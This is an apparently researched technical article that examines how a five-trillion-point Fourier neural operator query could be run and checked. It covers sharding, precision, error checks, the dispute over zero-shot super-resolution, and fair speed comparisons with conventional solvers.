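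Local layers make this method harder because each block then needs margins that grow with every layer. A network whose global path carries much more information than a million modes would also need more memory. But for a plain FNO, the main benefit of a large cluster is speed, so knowing that a model handled five trillion data points tells us little about the hardware unless we also know the run time.

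### Moving the data, and keeping the machines in step

A customer's data may have to travel to the cluster first. Over a 100-gigabit link, 20 terabytes take

20 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 1,600 seconds

or about 27 minutes. A one-gigabit office connection would take almost two days. A starting state alone, at 13 gigabytes, takes about a second on the faster link.

The user rarely needs to download the whole output. An engineer who wants to know where a chip overheats could leave the full history on the cluster and download only the highest temperature at each point in space, which is another 13 gigabytes.

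Inside the data centre, the machines can read in parallel if the file is already in pieces. Both 2022 teams stored their fields in Zarr, a format that splits a large grid into chunks, so that each accelerator could fetch its own part. If the storage system can deliver a terabyte a second in total, loading 20 terabytes takes 20 seconds, which is still longer than the 8 seconds of arithmetic.

One slow accelerator delays all the others, because each must receive data from every other one before it can start the next step of a transform. If each accelerator finishes a given step on time in 99.9% of cases, the chance that all 4,225 do so is only about 1.5%, so almost every step has to wait for at least one.

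A failed machine can stop the whole query. If an accelerator fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 4,225 has a failure about every 10 hours. A ten-minute query would fail less than 2% of the time, and the user could run it again. A month of training would have about 70 failures, so the program has to save its progress regularly and restart from the last saved state.

The number format affects all of these figures, since two-byte channels take half as long to send as four-byte ones. But two-byte formats are less precise. Half precision (FP16) stores a temperature near 80 degrees to the nearest 0.06 degrees, and BF16, a two-byte format popular for AI, only to the nearest half degree.

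Half precision is also a problem for Fourier transforms, because they add up many values. The largest number FP16 can represent is 65,504. Adding 1,495 temperatures of 80 degrees along one axis gives 119,600, which is too large. BF16 can represent much larger numbers but would round the sum heavily. A program can avoid the overflow by scaling the temperatures down first or by using four bytes per number during the transform. The traffic figures above assume four bytes for each of the two parts of a complex number, even though the stored channels use two bytes per value.

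### What the founders say about their own system

In their Latent Space interview, the founders call this process sharding, a general term for splitting data among machines. Summify's *Latent Space Podcast* dates the interview to 4 September 2026.

Their reason for building a new system is that a sample can be too large for a node, and the arithmetic is consistent with this. Even before the network adds any channels, one trillion values at four bytes each take up 4 terabytes, more than the 2.3 terabytes in a node of eight 288-gigabyte accelerators. On an older node with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators, 160 billion values would fill the memory.

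The basic method dates back to at least 2022, when Grady and colleagues divided both the fields and the weights of an FNO. Their distributed Fourier transform was based on older methods from conventional computing. Summify calls the infrastructure "fundamentally new", which may be fair compared with the usual software for language models, much of which assumes that a sample fits on one accelerator or in one node.

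The company may still have solved problems that the published programs did not. A single model for many kinds of physics has to accept grids of different shapes and different numbers of physical quantities, and a division that suits a long, narrow pipe may be inefficient for a flat chip. The system also has to handle both training and queries, and run on many more accelerators than the 512 that Grady and colleagues used. Any of these problems could justify a new system, but the founders have not said which, if any, theirs addresses.

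Accelerated Understanding has also not disclosed which axes the system divides, how much data the machines exchange, or how much speed the system loses as the cluster grows. The whole input may not have been in fast memory at once.

Multiplying the number of accelerators by the memory of each, then dividing by five trillion, would give an upper limit on the bytes available per data point. About 128 bytes would hold 64 two-byte channels at every grid point. If the limit were below two bytes, the cluster could not have held even the raw input in half precision, and the model would have had to compress the data or process them in portions.

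## Checking whether the answer is right

A five-trillion-point query can run to completion and still return an inaccurate answer. The table lists six checks in the order an evaluator would run them, with a rough estimate of the resources each needs for the example grid of 1,495 points along each of four axes.

| Check | Extra cost at five trillion points | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error against a trusted solver | From a night on one accelerator to a large part of a supercomputer | Small features, if the result is a single average |
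| Error as the grid gets finer | About 7% of the original query | Errors that are the same on every grid |
| Energy at each wavelength | One Fourier transform of the output | Features in the wrong place |
| Residual | One pass through the output | Wrong starting conditions, and small errors that grow |
| Response to a distant change | One more full query per change | Places and patterns that nobody tried |
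| Time and cost at equal accuracy | Several solver runs on coarser grids | The cost of training, unless the evaluator adds it |

### Error against a trusted solver

The usual measure is the relative error,

√( Σ (p − u)² ) / √( Σ u² )

where p is the prediction at a grid point, u is the trusted value there, and the sums run over all points.

An average error can hide a serious local one. Suppose a model misses a hot spot 50 micrometres wide and 20 degrees hotter than the rest of a 15-millimetre chip. The spot covers about one part in 90,000 of the chip's surface, so the root-mean-square error is 0.07 degrees. If the chip is at 80 degrees Celsius, the relative error is 0.08%. In kelvin it is 0.02%, because the chip's temperature is a larger number on that scale. An evaluator should therefore also report the largest error, and measure temperatures as a rise above the surroundings.

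The trusted answer needs checking too. In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) compared neural operators with conventional solvers, using solutions on a 512 × 512 grid as the reference for one of their problems. One run of a solver on that same grid appeared extremely accurate, but they left it out of their trend line because it shared the reference's discretization error, the error that comes from using a finite number of points.

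As estimated earlier, a conventional program could produce a whole history of this size overnight for some flows. For a single moment with five trillion points, the evaluator would need to run a very large simulation or use data from an existing one, such as the public turbulence data from Yeung's group.

An evaluator can also get an exact answer without a solver by writing down a formula for the temperature, putting it into the heat equation, and working out which heat sources would produce it. The model receives those sources, and the formula gives the right answer at all five trillion points. Such formulas are usually smoother and simpler than the temperature in a real chip, so a model that scores well on them still needs to be tested on more realistic cases.

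### Error as the grid gets finer

The next check is the refinement test described earlier, for example with 374, 748 and 1,495 points along each axis. The two coarser runs together have about 7% as many points as the finest one, so this is one of the checks that need the least computation.

With a conventional solver, an answer that stops changing is probably close to the true solution of the equation. With a neural operator, the evidence is weaker. Kovachki, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Operator*, bound the total error by the sum of two parts:

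total error ≤ discretization error + approximation error

The discretization error is the difference between the network's output on this grid and its output on an infinitely fine one. The approximation error is the difference between the output on the infinitely fine grid and the true answer. A finer grid reduces only the discretization error, so a chip's predicted peak temperature could settle at 89 degrees as the grid is refined, even though the true value is 95.

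Discretization error builds up through the network. According to *Stability and Discretization Error of State Space Model Neural Operators* (2026), each layer passes on the error in its input and adds more by replacing an integral with a sum over grid points. *Operator Learning* (2025) distinguishes between the error from running a fixed network on a finite grid and the error from training it on one, and considers the second more relevant. A network trained only on coarse examples may have learned a slightly wrong rule, which no grid at query time can correct.

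### From one trillion to five trillion

The fivefold increase from the training inputs to the query could have been made in at least three ways, which test different abilities. The table shows them for a training grid with 1,000 points per axis.

| Change | New grid | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Finer grid, same region and time span | About 1,495 points per axis | Detail between the training points |
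| Larger region, same spacing | 1,710 points along each direction of space, 1,000 moments | Influences over distances longer than any in training |
| Longer time span, same interval | 1,000 points along each direction of space, 5,000 moments | Slow changes, and errors that build up |

The second and third changes are the most likely to make a plain Fourier neural operator fail, because each of its weights applies to waves identified by how many crests fit across the whole region. Suppose it has learned to halve the height of a one-crest temperature wave on a ring in one prediction. On a ring twice as long, the one-crest wave is also twice as long, so the heat equation makes it fade at a quarter of the rate, and it should keep 84% of its height (0.5 to the power of ¼). The network would apply the same weight and keep 50%. A designer can avoid this by giving the network the physical size of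 the region or by defining the weights in terms of physical wavelengths. Whether Accelerated Understanding does either is unknown.

Grid refinement at least stays within the region covered by the training outputs. *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* (Subedi and Tewari, 2026) gives an extreme example of going outside it, in which a network trained only on outputs between positions 0 and 1 has no basis for predicting outputs between 5 and 6.

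An evaluator can test the step at a smaller scale, where trusted answers are easy to get. For instance, the company could train a network on grids of up to one billion points, then test it on grids of five billion with each of the three changes in turn. If the network fails, it may also fail at the larger step. Passing would be encouraging, though the larger grid may contain kinds of detail that the smaller ones do not.

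### The dispute over finer grids

Zero-shot super-resolution is when a network trained on coarse grids makes accurate predictions on finer ones without retraining. Li and colleagues reported it for the Fourier neural operator in 2020. In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (2025), Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues tested the claim on three standard problems: Darcy flow (fluid seeping through a porous material), Burgers' equation and the Navier–Stokes equations for turbulent flow. They tuned the network separately for each problem and used a public software library that Anandkumar co-wrote.

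Sakarvadia and colleagues split the task into two parts. First they removed all but the longest waves from the data and changed only the number of grid points. In the Darcy test, for example, the data had waves with up to 8 crests, and the grids had 16, 32, 64 or 128 points per side. Then they kept the grid at 128 points per side and changed how many short waves the data contained. In both cases the networks put false energy into short waves. They report that when the grid and the waves changed together, as in a real query, the loss varied across test resolutions by factors of 1 for Darcy flow, 2 for Burgers' equation and 10 for Navier–Stokes.

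In the Darcy test, a network trained with 16 points per side produced visible stripes when it ran with 128. The average error alone would not have revealed them, since the factor of 1 presumably means that the overall loss hardly changed. In the Navier–Stokes tests, such artefacts also grew from one time step to the next.

Part of the problem is aliasing. A grid with r points along an axis can represent waves with up to r/2 crests. A wave with n crests, where n is between r/2 and r, looks exactly like one with r − n crests. For example, on an axis with 1,000 points, a wave with 900 crests looks like one with 100. *Representation Equivalent Neural Operators* (Bartolucci, de Bézenac and colleagues, 2023) defines an aliasing error for whole networks, as a mismatch between the continuous operator and its version on a grid, and shows how this error can spread from layer to layer. It also defines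 a class of networks in which this error is zero.

Avoiding aliasing does not supply the missing detail, however. Sakarvadia and colleagues tested a convolutional neural operator designed to avoid aliasing, and trained it on Darcy data with 16 points per side. The energies in its output were correct up to 8 crests, the most that grid can represent, but dropped sharply beyond that, with no finer detail added, true or false.

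Their own remedy is to train on several resolutions. Training on two resolutions improved results mainly at those two. Training on all four improved results at all four, even when most of the examples were coarse ones, which take less compute. In one mixture, 70% of the examples came from one resolution and 10% from each of the others.

A few months earlier, Anandkumar and her colleagues had given a more favourable account of neural operators in *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (Berner, Liu-Schiaffini et al., 2025). They trained several networks on Navier–Stokes flows with 128 points per side. The Fourier neural operator had about the same error on coarser and finer grids, while a U-Net, a common image network, did well only at 128. Training the U-Net on 64, 128 and 256 points made it accurate at those sizes, but its error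 still rose on finer grids. Berner and colleagues conclude that training on several resolutions cannot replace an architecture that is consistent across grids.

They also derive that the error on a new grid is at most the error on the training grid plus the discretization errors of the two grids. If both grids are fine enough, the discretization errors are small and the accuracy carries over. They add that at least some of the training data must be fine enough to resolve the physics.

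Subedi and Tewari make that condition precise. They first prove that super-resolution can be impossible, by constructing simple operators that agree at every training point but differ in between. No amount of data on the coarse grid can tell these operators apart, so every possible network must sometimes be wrong on the finer one. They then show that smoothness removes the obstacle. If neither the true output nor the prediction can change too abruptly, then for uniform grids in d dimensions

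error on the finer grid ≤ 2 × error on the training grid + 8c²d / N²

where both errors are mean squared errors, N is the number of training points per axis, and c is the steepest slope, expressed as the change it would produce across the whole region. (This is the version for fields with a limited slope. A more general one covers rougher fields.) The size of the finer grid does not appear in the bound, so what matters is how well the training grid covers the region.

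For 1,000 training points along each of four axes, the last term corresponds to a typical error of 0.0057c. If the steepest slope would raise the temperature by 20 degrees over the whole width of the chip, c is 20 and the bound is 0.1 degrees. If the temperature rises by 20 degrees within 50 micrometres, c is 6,000 and the bound is 34 degrees. The model's actual error might be much smaller, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee about the hot spot.

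Much of the disagreement is therefore about the resolution of the training data. A trillion-point training grid would probably be enough for smooth temperature fields but might not be for turbulence. However, some of the false short waves that Sakarvadia and colleagues found appeared even when the training grid could represent every wave in the data, so an evaluator should test each model instead of relying on the theory. The company's practice of starting with lower resolutions might help, since its model was presumably trained on grids of several sizes, though apparently none as large as the query.

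### Energy at each wavelength

An evaluator can check for blurring and false detail by splitting the output into waves and comparing the energy at each wavelength with that of a trusted solution. Too little energy at short wavelengths means the prediction is too smooth, while too much suggests aliasing or another artefact.

For one quantity on the full grid, the transform moves about 40 terabytes of data between machines. With the 4,225 accelerators in the earlier example, that is about 9 gigabytes each, which takes a fraction of a second on a fast network. If there is no full reference, the evaluator can compare a few small regions with conventional simulations, or check the answer against known statistical laws for turbulence.

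This check can't detect errors in position. A ring with temperatures 6, 2, 2 and 2 has the same energy at each wavelength as a ring with 2, 6, 2 and 2, although the hot point has moved.

### The residual

The residual is the amount by which the predicted field fails to satisfy its equation. For heat, the program calculates how fast the temperature changes at each point, subtracts the rate the heat equation gives, and reports the difference in degrees per second. This takes only a few dozen operations per point, uses data only from immediate neighbours, and requires no trusted solution for comparison. At five trillion points, reading the output takes longer than the arithmetic.

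For heat, a small residual is strong evidence that the answer is right. If the residual never exceeds 0.1 degrees per second, and the starting and edge temperatures are correct, the error after ten seconds is at most 1 degree. The starting and edge temperatures matter because a wrong answer can have zero residual. With no heat sources, a uniform temperature of 20 degrees satisfies the heat equation exactly, even if the block actually started at 80.

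Storing the numbers at too low a precision can make the calculation inaccurate. For temperatures near 80 degrees and points 10 micrometres apart in silicon, half-precision rounding produces a false residual of up to 110,000 degrees per second along each axis. A small hot spot that warms by 20 degrees in 30 microseconds heats up at about 670,000 degrees per second, so rounding could account for a large part of the result. In single precision, the false residual is negligible here, at most about 14 degrees per second along each axis.

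Chaotic systems pose a deeper problem because small errors grow. A simple example is the rule "double the number and drop the digits before the decimal point". Suppose a model starts from the right number, 0.137, makes an error of 0.001 in the first step, and then follows the rule perfectly.

| Step | Correct value | Model's value | Difference | Residual of this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0 | – |
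| 1 | 0.274 | 0.275 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.536 | 0.600 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.072 | 0.200 | 0.128 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.144 | 0.400 | 0.256 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.288 | 0.800 | 0.512 | 0 |

The average residual over ten steps is 0.0001, yet the final value is 0.800 instead of 0.288. The model's sequence would be fully correct if the starting value were 0.1375. Similarly, a turbulent flow with a low residual may be close to a possible flow, but not the one that follows from the user's input. For a chaotic problem, the evaluator should compare individual points only over a short initial period, then compare averages and extremes over many runs.

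### Feedback from the equations

The residual is also one of the founders' two main reasons for confidence in their model. According to Summify, they use it as a training signal, which gives the model feedback at every point. A human rating, by comparison, gives a language model one judgement on a whole answer. The founders believe this detailed feedback lets the model become more accurate than its original training data.

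The idea is plausible because training examples that a simulator produced on a coarse grid contain that grid's errors, and checking against the equation on a finer grid can reveal them. Berner and colleagues point out that a program can calculate this signal for any input at any resolution, including inputs nobody has simulated. They also warn that developers must balance it carefully against the error on real examples.

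Sakarvadia and colleagues had less success. They gave the equation 10%, 25% or 50% of the weight in training, using a method from Anandkumar's own research. On all three of their problems, training on data alone gave the lowest error, and performance worsened as the equation's share increased. They suggest that the combined objective may be hard to optimize. The company may have overcome this with more computing power and more experience of the method, but it has published no comparison of the same model with and without the feedback.

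Training on the residual also makes it less useful as a test. A network may learn to keep its residual low without reducing the error, for example by smoothing away a feature it would otherwise get wrong. The evaluator then has to give more weight to checks that weren't used in training. Training on the residual also requires a correct equation. If the real chip has a thin layer of trapped air that the equation omits, training will push the model towards the wrong temperature.

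### Response to a distant change

To find out whether a model uses the far parts of its input, an evaluator can change one of them and check how the output changes elsewhere. For example, the evaluator might run the model on the 15-millimetre chip with and without an extra heat source at the left edge, then compare the temperatures at the right edge. The right edge should not have warmed measurably one millisecond after the source switches on, because the heat has not had time to cross the chip, but it should have after a second. A model can fail this test by showing the warming too early, too weakly or not at all.

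If the material's properties do not change with temperature, the difference between the two runs obeys the heat equation with the extra source as its only source. Far from that source the difference is smooth, so a conventional solver can calculate it on a coarse grid. This gives the evaluator a trusted answer for the distant response without simulating all five trillion points.

A weak response can be correct. As Kossaifi and colleagues note, the next hour's weather depends mostly on local conditions. The test has to use a problem and a time span in which distant conditions affect the result. It should also include a change of pattern, such as moving heat between neighbouring transistors without altering their total. A change like this should barely affect the far side of the chip in a heat problem, but it might in a sound problem, and a network that loses short waves through truncation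 could fail to reproduce the effect. Every change requires another full query, so in practice an evaluator could try only a handful.

Language models can likewise accept an input without using all of it. Evaluators commonly test for this by placing facts at different points in a long text and asking questions that depend on them. The usable context length is the length up to which the answers stay good, and it can be much shorter than the advertised one. For example, Subquadratic's 2026 score on a test about 1% as long as its model's advertised limit is no evidence of how well the model uses longer inputs.

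### Time and cost at equal accuracy

A coarser grid makes a conventional solver faster but increases its error. Speed comparisons that ignore this are common. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, give two rules for a fair comparison. The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal run time, and the conventional method must be efficient for the problem.

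They searched for papers, up to April 2023, that used machine learning to solve fluid-related equations and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of the 82 they found, 76 claimed that machine learning did better. Of those 76, 60 (79%) broke at least one of the rules, two were doubtful, and 14 made a fair comparison. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional methods. The conventional method won in seven. One claimed speedup of 24 times became a slowdown of 10 times. The Fourier neural operator was among the three exceptions, but its advantage on two-dimensional flow shrank from about 1,000 times to 7 times. The stronger conventional method reached comparable accuracy on a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, although each cell held more information than an ordinary grid point.

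The same effect could be very large for a five-trillion-point query. In the earlier estimate, a conventional program took about eight and a half hours on one accelerator for a flow with 1,000 points along each axis. Suppose its error is 0.01% and the neural operator's is 1%. If the flow is smooth and the solver's error falls fourfold when the spacing halves, the conventional program could match the neural operator's accuracy on a grid ten times coarser along every axis, including time. That grid would have a ten-thousandth as many points, so the run would take about three seconds. To be faster at the same accuracy, the neural operator would need to finish in less time than that, even though its output has more points.

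Newer studies have made fairer comparisons, with mixed results:

- *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025) takes the conventional side, as its title suggests. Its alternative is a finite-difference solver that learns the coefficients of the equation from data by linear regression, so it keeps the structure of a conventional method.
- *DGNet* (2026) reports that a neural solver matched a fine-mesh solver at a fraction of the cost, on an equation that describes nerve signals. The comparison follows the first rule. Whether it follows the second depends on whether a faster conventional method exists for that equation.
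- *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) coarsens the conventional solver until the errors match and finds speedups of about 2 times for heat and 4 times for advection, in which a flow carries something along. It also cites McGreivy and Hakim for a best speedup of 7%, apparently a misreading of the factor of 7.

Huang and Stuart published the most thorough of the recent comparisons in September 2026. Andrew Stuart co-authored the original paper on the Fourier neural operator, so he is unlikely to be hostile to the method. Their study covers Darcy flow, turbulent flow in two dimensions and the pressure on the surface of a vehicle. They leave out the computation needed for training, an omission that favours the neural operator.

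The neural operator could be substantially faster than the conventional solver on all three problems at low to moderate accuracy, but the conventional solver did better at high accuracy. On Darcy flow, the neural operator's errors ranged from 0.5% to 10%. It needed far more arithmetic than the conventional solver to reach the same error, but graphics chips suit that type of arithmetic, and it ran about ten times faster on a graphics chip than on ordinary processors. The conventional solver ran on a single processor core, so some of the neural operator's speed advantage in this test comes from the hardware.

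Its accuracy also improved slowly with more training data. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 examples reduced the error from 0.92% to 0.49%. At that rate, halving the error takes about ten times as many examples, which would be very expensive if each one held a trillion values.

Huang and Stuart attribute the savings on the other two problems to computation that the neural operator skips. In the turbulent flow, one prediction replaces many short time steps. For the vehicle, the network predicts the pressure on the surface without calculating the airflow around it. A model that predicts five trillion points throughout a volume doesn't get the second kind of saving, so it would do best on problems where conventional solvers need many steps.

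### One model for several fields of physics

The founders are also confident because, they report, one general model outperforms specialist models of the same size. They say fields such as semiconductors, energy and aerospace share principles, including the conservation of energy.

This could be true but less impressive than it sounds. Latent Space notes that public datasets in many areas of physics have only tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. A very large specialist trained on so little data may memorize it, which would make it easy to beat. In the Darcy tests by Huang and Stuart, a network with about 18 times as many weights in its Fourier layers as the next largest one reduced the error only from 0.49% to 0.47%, so a small specialist would have been nearly as good as a large one.

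A convincing test would compare the general model with the best specialist of any size. Both would get the same examples from the specialist's field, and the developers would put as much effort into tuning the specialist as the general model. The test would report results for each field separately, since an average could hide a field in which the general model does worse. It would also include a field new to both models, with a small number of examples to learn from. If the general model needed far fewer examples to do as well as the specialist, that would be good evidence that it had learned something that carries over to new fields.

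Even if the general model clearly beat a specialist, that would not show that its answer to the August query was right. The shared training might have improved its predictions on small grids but not on grids larger than those it trained on. The evaluator could check this by running both models through the same refinement test.

### What a full report of the August test would contain

A full report would first supply the basic details missing from the launch coverage, from the physical problem and the meaning of "data point" to the hardware, run time and cost. It would also contain:

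- The material constants, starting conditions and conditions at the edges, together with the size of the smallest feature that the user needs to see.
- The size, physical extent and time span of the largest training examples, so that readers can tell whether the query was finer, larger or longer.
- The average and largest errors against a named solver, with an estimate of the solver's own error. For a chaotic problem, the report would also say how long the two solutions stayed close and compare their averages afterwards.
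- The same results on at least two coarser grids, and the energy at each wavelength beside the solver's.
- The residual in physical units, the method of calculating it, and whether the model had trained on it.
- The output's response to a few distant changes, beside the correct response.
- The time and price of an efficient solver with the same error, and the cost of producing the training data and training the model.
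- The number of large queries the company attempted, and how the others turned out. McGreivy and Hakim sampled papers from this field and found 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 gave only positive ones, and none gave only negative ones.
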